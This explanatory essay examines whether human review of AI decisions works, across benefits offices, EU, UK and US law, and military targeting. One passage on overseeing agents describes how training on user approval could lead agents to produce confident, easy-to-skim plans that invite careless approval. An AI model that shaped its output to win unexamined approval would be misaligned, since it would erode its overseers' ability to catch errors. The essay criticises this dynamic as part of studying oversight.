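Good results in the first year may not last, because the officers who check the system learned the job by deciding claims themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem, mainly in industrial plants, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to watch a process that rarely goes wrong and take over when it does, often in an unusual and difficult situation. But people keep a skill by using it, and automation takes away most of the practice.

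Bainbridge also noticed that the first operators of an automated plant had years of manual experience that later operators would lack. The benefits office could likewise run well for a decade on the experience of officers who learned the job before the system arrived. Their successors would have fewer difficult cases to learn from, especially if the system worked well.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to help doctors find polyps. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence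 interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the study was observational, so it can't show that the AI caused it. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The centres also carried out many more colonoscopies in the later period, including those done with the AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to mark polyps. That habit might fade faster than a lost skill would return.

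In a 2026 randomised trial of how AI assistance affects learning a new skill, Anthropic asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete a coding task with a software library they did not know. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, the engineers with the AI scored 50% on average and those without it 67%. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find and explain a mistake in code. Those with the AI finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

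How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four who delegated everything to it averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. The groups were tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more capable engineers may have asked better questions. The quiz came minutes after the task, so the trial can't show whether the gap would last. The results do suggest that an office should be careful about training new officers on claims that already include a recommendation.

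### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Its user is trying to get a job done while also acting as its safety check, so she starts to take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is right because it passes its tests. As she works through less herself, she understands less of what she is approving.

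They also describe how the decline could reinforce itself. Developers may train or evaluate agents on how often users approve the agents' actions. If tired users approve anything that reads well, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, even if no developer intends it. These make careless approval more likely.

The paper bases its argument on other research, some of it only loosely related to oversight, such as users' own accounts of losing concentration and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with an AI. Approval fatigue is well documented within a single session, but a tired person can recover overnight. A stronger test would follow the same overseers for a year, plant errors in the work they review, and compare them with people who do the work themselves.

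Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, because people whose skills have declined are less able to judge them. This argument about explanations is weaker when checking takes little skill, such as seeing that a highlighted route crosses a wall.

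### Rotation and unaided practice

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks and having them regularly do the underlying work without AI. Rotation is a reasonable response to boredom and fatigue, but it will not preserve officers' skill at deciding claims if they only move from reviewing one set of AI recommendations to another. They also need to spend some of their time deciding claims without AI.

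If officers decide 500 of the 10,000 claims each month without the system as practice, they will get about 35 wrong, compared with the system's 20. Claimants should not have to bear those extra mistakes for the sake of training. The office can avoid most of them by running the system in the background and comparing its answer with the officer's before sending any letter. If the officers' errors are unrelated to the system's, the two will disagree on about 52 of the 500 claims, and a senior officer could investigate those in 26 hours at 30 minutes each.

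This arrangement would also provide the blind second review, because the officer decides without seeing the recommendation. The office would learn how accurate its officers are unaided, and the officers would learn which of their decisions were wrong. No experiment has established how much unaided work is needed to maintain a skill, so the 5% share is a guess. The office should increase it if officers' unaided accuracy falls from one year to the next.

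### When to stop nominal review

Sometimes the tests will show that review does not work and that the office can't afford to fix it. Suppose officers spend two minutes on each of 10,000 claims a month, or about 330 hours in total, and catch 14% of the 400 wrong recommendations, close to the rate among Anthropic's testers. They correct 56 decisions. If they also overturn 1% of the 9,600 right recommendations, they introduce 96 errors, and the office would make fewer mistakes without review.

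The same 330 hours would be enough for 1,000 full decisions at 20 minutes each. In the earlier routing example, unaided officers cut the error rate from 16% to 8% on claims the system was uncertain about. Giving officers 1,000 of these claims would prevent about 80 errors. The office could reserve some of the hours for random checks of the other claims.

Dropping the two-minute review is the better choice when tests show that it removes few errors or adds some, the office can't give reviewers the time or facts to do better, and other safeguards protect against the same harm. An automatic check and a cap on the amount could protect against wrongful payments. For refusals, the office could delay the letter, tell the claimant which facts the system relied on and make it easy to correct them.

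If a mistake would be severe and irreversible, and no other safeguard would catch it, weak review is a reason to slow the work down or take the decision away from the AI system. Removing the reviewer instead would only make the existing danger easier to see.

A weak review can lead the rest of the office to take fewer precautions because every file carries a signature. The supplier and the officer who checks the output may each be less thorough because they rely on the other's checks. Some managers may not see this harm and may want to keep the review in case it catches something. If the office drops the review, it should also stop telling claimants that a person has checked their claim.

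## What the law requires and who answers for the result

An office may keep a reviewer who catches few errors because it believes the law requires one. Under several laws, much depends on whether a person took part in a decision, but the laws differ on what counts as taking part. The test in some is whether the person could have changed the result, and in others whether they looked at enough evidence to have a reason to change it.

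### When a score is already the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing", such as the refusal of a benefit, if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The safeguards include the right to have a human intervene, to give one's side and to contest the result.

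An organisation might try to use the word "solely" to avoid the rule by having a person sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled out one version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score for how likely someone is to repay a loan. A woman who had been refused a loan asked what information the agency held about her. It told her the score and outlined the method, but kept the details secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses a consumer loan "in almost all cases" if the score is too low.

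The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the credit agency could avoid Article 22 by calling its score mere preparation, while the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

It is less clear how far the ruling applies to an office that runs its own system. The court worried about a gap in protection because three parties were involved, and a benefits office could at least be made to explain its own software. But the court's reasoning depends on how much the score influences the result, and an officer can be influenced as easily by the office's own system as by another company's.

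European data protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) count a person's involvement in a decision only if that person has the authority and competence to change it and considers all the relevant data. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

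Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that a reform proposed by the European Commission would make it weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, the member states dropped that change in a later draft. The reform was still under negotiation in June 2026. That month, in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) complained from the opposite side that the member states were giving regulators too much power to interpret the rules.

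### What the AI Act adds, and when

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers the reviewer in more detail. Its most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems. One example in the European Commission's *Essential Services* closely matches the benefits office. In it, a system works out whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler.

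Two articles divide the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of what the Act calls automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must keep the system's logs for at least six months, tell claimants that it uses the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights.

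In December 2026 neither article applies yet. They were due to take effect for systems like this one in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), passed in July, postponed that to 2 December 2027. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were running late. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that installs its system now and makes no significant design changes could therefore have more than three years before Article 14 or 26 applies to it.

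The same regulation softened a duty that already applies. Organisations used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they must take measures to help staff develop that understanding. So for now, the reviewer's legal position in an EU benefits office depends mainly on the GDPR.

### Britain, California and Arizona

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The UK now allows most automated decisions as long as people can learn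 about them, respond, contest them and get a human to intervene. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

California's privacy regulator adopted the most precise test in 2025. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. They don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business must tell people about the technology beforehand, explain on request how it was used and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Public bodies are exempt, so the rules would cover a private lender but not a state benefits office.

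Earlier drafts of the Californian rules would also have covered technology that served as a key factor in a person's decision, but the regulator dropped that provision after businesses objected. If a bank clerk reads the whole file and then follows the score nearly every time, California's rules probably wouldn't cover the bank, while in the EU the score might still count as the decision.

Some American states have written narrower rules for health insurers. Since 2025, California has required that a licensed professional, not an AI tool, make any decision to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. A doctor who signed refusals in batches without opening the files, as former Cigna employees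 described, would struggle to meet that standard.

### Two minutes a file

Suppose a benefits officer is trained and has full authority to replace any recommendation, but her schedule allows two minutes for a file that takes five to read.

| Test | What it asks of the person | Officer with two minutes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, as the 2018 guidelines read it | Authority and competence to change the decision, and consideration of all the relevant data | Probably fails, because she can't read all the data | In force |
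| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Power to override, competence, training, authority and support, with effective oversight | Has the power; support and effectiveness are doubtful | Applies from December 2027, or August 2030 for public bodies' existing systems |
| UK law | Meaningful involvement | Doubtful | In force |
| California | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | Fails on analysis | Businesses only, from January 2027 |

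She has authority under all four tests, and that is the easiest thing for her office to document. None of the tests specifies how much time she must have. The office could also cite Article 26(3) of the AI Act, which leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A claimant's lawyer would reply that a person can't consider data she had no time to read, and that Article 14 requires effective oversight.

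A court would learn little from the share of recommendations that officers follow. In the last section's two-minute example, officers followed the system on 98.5% of claims, and officers who made no mistakes would follow it on 96%. The times at which officers opened each document would be more useful evidence.

If the two-minute review doesn't count, the office is making automated decisions and needs a law that authorises them. The better arrangement in the last section was to drop that review and spend the same hours deciding 1,000 doubtful claims properly. But that would leave 9,000 claims openly automated, which would breach Article 22 in an EU country without an authorising law. The office therefore has an incentive to keep the two-minute review, which leads to more mistakes but makes its breach harder to prove. Legislators could remove that incentive by authorising automation for specified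 claims, on condition that an officer with enough time handles any refusal a claimant contests. British law is already closer to this, but its starting presumption against automation is weaker.

### Is awareness the right duty?

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that the Act appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they think it addresses the bias badly. The duty to keep reviewers aware of the bias falls on the provider, but the bias occurs in the deployer's office, where workload, fatigue, training and accountability all affect it. A provider can warn about over-reliance in the manual, but it can't stop a manager from setting a target of thirty files an hour. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that many providers will treat the warning as enough.

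Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that anyone could enforce the duty. A single wrong approval rarely shows bias, because a reviewer may have misjudged the case for other reasons. Recreating the whole review process as an experiment afterwards would probably cost too much. For some decisions, people don't even agree on what an unbiased answer would be. Suppose a supplier's hiring tool should select minority candidates at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If it picks three out of ten women and four out of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, but a reviewer may reasonably see no unfairness in a difference of one person. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine how the review was set up, including the time stamps on decisions.

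The experiments described earlier mostly support their first complaint. Physicians trained to evaluate AI output still followed errors planted in it. Warnings have helped in some experiments, but being aware of the problem doesn't help an officer who lacks the time to act on it.

Giving the provider a duty still makes some sense, because it designs the approval screen. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the best screen cut the share of unsafe requests that people approved from 55% to 24%. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that suppliers control the interface, but they read Article 26 as giving deployers a parallel duty, arguing that nobody can have the "necessary" training for oversight without learning about the one bias the Act mentions. Their reading is plausible, but no court has tested it yet.

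The Act mentions over-reliance on AI but not under-reliance, which could also give suppliers worried about fines a reason to make reviewers too suspicious. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards now being drafted should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, which would cover both mistakes.

They point to a further gap in how the Act decides which systems are high-risk. A supplier can assess its own system as exempt if, for instance, the system only supports a human assessment. The Commission's examples include a tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler, which is exempt partly because the case handler "must review" the relevant information in the reports. Research on automation bias casts doubt on whether she does, and because the tool is exempt, the duty to keep her aware of that bias does not apply.

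Seeded errors would make the duty easier to enforce than Laux and Ruschemeier suppose. At two minutes a file, officers would review a hundred seeded files in a little over three hours, far less time than it would take to restage the process for a trial. A regulator could ask for the catch rate and wrongful override rate without having to prove what any officer was thinking. These rates would show whether the office had any reason to believe its review worked, though not whether bias affected the refusal of a particular claim.

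Even perfect compliance with the AI Act might not satisfy the GDPR. EU data protection bodies have suggested that qualified oversight under the Act could ensure that a decision isn't solely automated. Laux and Ruschemeier disagree, because the SCHUFA ruling concerns how the whole decision is made, while the Act concerns how the supplier and the deployer have set up the system. A well-trained officer who understands automation bias may still let the recommendation determine the decision.

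### Can oversight rules protect bad systems?

Ben Green (2022) made a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, arguing that the evidence mostly shows people can't oversee algorithms well. All 41 policies he examined from around the world assumed that they can, whether the policies restricted decisions made solely by machines, required officials to keep their discretion, or asked for "meaningful" human input. Such policies may therefore do harm, because a government can answer criticism of a faulty system by pointing to the official who has the last word, and so keep using a tool it could not have defended without that oversight.

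In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis objected that the judge who sentenced him had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose workings its maker kept secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed such scores, largely because judges remained free to disagree with them, and required a written warning about the tool's limits. It did not ask for evidence that judges who read the warning would use the score better.

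Australia's Robodebt scheme supports Green's point in another way. Its central mistake was to spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and treat any mismatch with her fortnightly reports as a debt. A careful officer could have cancelled individual notices, but the method would have kept producing more. In 2019, facing a court challenge, the government conceded that averaging alone could not establish a debt.

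Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed human role works. The public and its representatives would then have to approve the plan. The benefits office, for example, would have to publish the error rate, the catch rate and the wrongful override rate before the system handled its first claim.

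There is still a good case for keeping rules that require a human role. Without Article 22, the Uber drivers would have had no basis for arguing that the company's review was a formality. The rules also guarantee claimants someone who can hear a fact that isn't in the file, which is where people have their clearest advantage over software. Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is also too sweeping, because the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County did resist faulty scores, and reviewers of company emissions caught about four in five of the simpler mistakes. Repealing the rules wouldn't produce the institutional review he wants, and many agencies would automate with less to stop them.

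The two approaches are compatible. A legislature could keep the right to human intervention and also bar an agency from citing its reviewers as a safeguard until it has measured what errors they catch. Laux and Ruschemeier come close to this when they argue that "effectively" in Article 14 has to mean something an authority can check.

### The moral crumple zone

When a reviewed decision turns out badly, the person who signed it is the easiest to find. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compared this person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it, because the blame falls on the nearest person, who may have had little control over what the system did.

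One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many early accounts blamed on operator error. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators did make mistakes, but they made them while relying on a misleading instrument that someone else had designed.

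The Uber crash in Arizona, described earlier, shows how differently the law can treat a company and its safety driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She bore some of the blame, but Uber had set up the job and chosen how closely to check on her.

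Under the GDPR, the benefits office answers for how it handles claimants' data, and the AI Act's fines fall on the provider or the deployer, so European law does not formally place the burden on the reviewer. Reviewers still become the crumple zone in other ways, such as through disciplinary hearings, malpractice suits and press reports. With two minutes a file, the officers miss 344 of the 400 wrong recommendations each month. If ten officers share the work, each signs about 34 wrong decisions a month, and any of those decisions could look careless if a journalist finds the family it hurt.

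In such cases, accident investigators ask whether a comparable person in the same position would have made the same mistake, a check often called the substitution test. The office could find out by planting the same kind of error in other officers' files. If most of them miss it, the fault probably lies in the workload or the screen, and disciplining one officer will not protect the next claimant. If nearly all of them catch it, the officer who missed the original error is more likely to be at fault.

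### Tracking and tracing

Moving blame away from the reviewer is only fair if someone else can be held responsible. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions for people to have the kind of control over a system that makes them responsible for it. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from debates on autonomous weapons, where almost everyone supported the idea although few could define it.

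*Tracking* requires the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. If those facts changed, its behaviour should change too. The benefits office wants to pay people who qualify. If a seasonal worker's low winter income makes her eligible but the system refuses her because her summer wages were high, it fails to track the office's reasons.

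*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others could rightly hold her responsible for those effects. An officer who signs recommendations she has no time to examine doesn't meet the first condition. The manager who bought the system might meet it, if she has seen the system's error rates and chose the two-minute schedule knowing what officers would miss at that pace.

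On this account, having a person approve each decision is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. An aircraft's automatic ground-avoidance system can satisfy both conditions even though it acts without the pilot's permission, because its designers understood its behaviour and it does what pilots want in the circumstances where they want it. A system in which people click "approve" on every decision may satisfy neither condition.

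The conditions are more useful for diagnosing failures than for certifying success. Tracking comes in degrees, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not say how many seasonal workers a system may wrongly refuse before control is lost. It is also unclear whose reasons should count when ministers want lower spending and caseworkers want fewer wrongful refusals. An organisation could meet the tracing condition on paper by naming a responsible executive who attends one briefing a year. A tribunal would have to ask what she knew and what she could have changed, just as it should ask about the reviewer.

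### A thousand targets in a day

All of these tests are hardest to meet in military targeting, because mistakes can kill people and the enemy may also be acting quickly. The US Department of Defense's main policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last rewritten in 2023. It requires such weapons to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, and what counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the circumstances. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

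The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Software that proposes targets for people to approve falls outside that definition, however fast it works. Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helps people find and choose targets. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, it helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

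A day has 86,400 seconds, so a single reviewer working without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets. But the number of reviewers is unknown, and the time available depends on it:

*seconds per check = 86,400 × reviewers ÷ (targets × checks per target)*

With 50 people working around the clock, every target could get two separate checks of 36 minutes each. Staff may also have examined many of the targets before the war began, in which case the pace of the strikes is a poor measure of the pace of review. The 86-second figure is a reason to ask for the staffing records, but it doesn't by itself show that nobody reviewed the targets.

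One strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November 2026, so the causes remain in dispute.

The reported causes would point to different failures. If the intelligence was out of date, a reviewer would have found that the target matched the file, however long she studied it. She would have needed a recent image. If someone gave a warning and others ignored it, a person had the right information but lacked the power to stop the strike. Both would be failures of tracking, since the operation did not respond to the fact that children were in the building. Only over-reliance on AI would be a failure of the reviewer's own judgement, and even that would raise the question of how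 much time and evidence she had.

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be true if the software correctly processed bad data, but it would still leave open whether a targeting system should warn users when its information about a building is years old.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The first statement doesn't show what that person knew. The second matters for tracing because a supplier that can't find out how its model was used can't answer for that use, so responsibility has to rest with people in the military who can find out. If nobody in the military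 can reconstruct it either, nobody meets the tracing condition, and whoever gave the last approval is most likely to take the blame.

### What Washington and Beijing said

In November 2026 President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

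Even if both governments put Bessent's version in writing, it would require very little. A reviewer with 86 seconds and an outdated file is involved in the decision, and so is the benefits officer with two minutes. "Control" is the stronger word, but neither government has said how to show that a person had it, and each would have to open its targeting records to prove it to the other.

The two countries made a narrower promise in November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise is easier to keep because a nuclear launch is a rare decision that a head of government expects to make in person. An air campaign like the one in Iran can require hundreds of decisions a day from people who are not publicly named.
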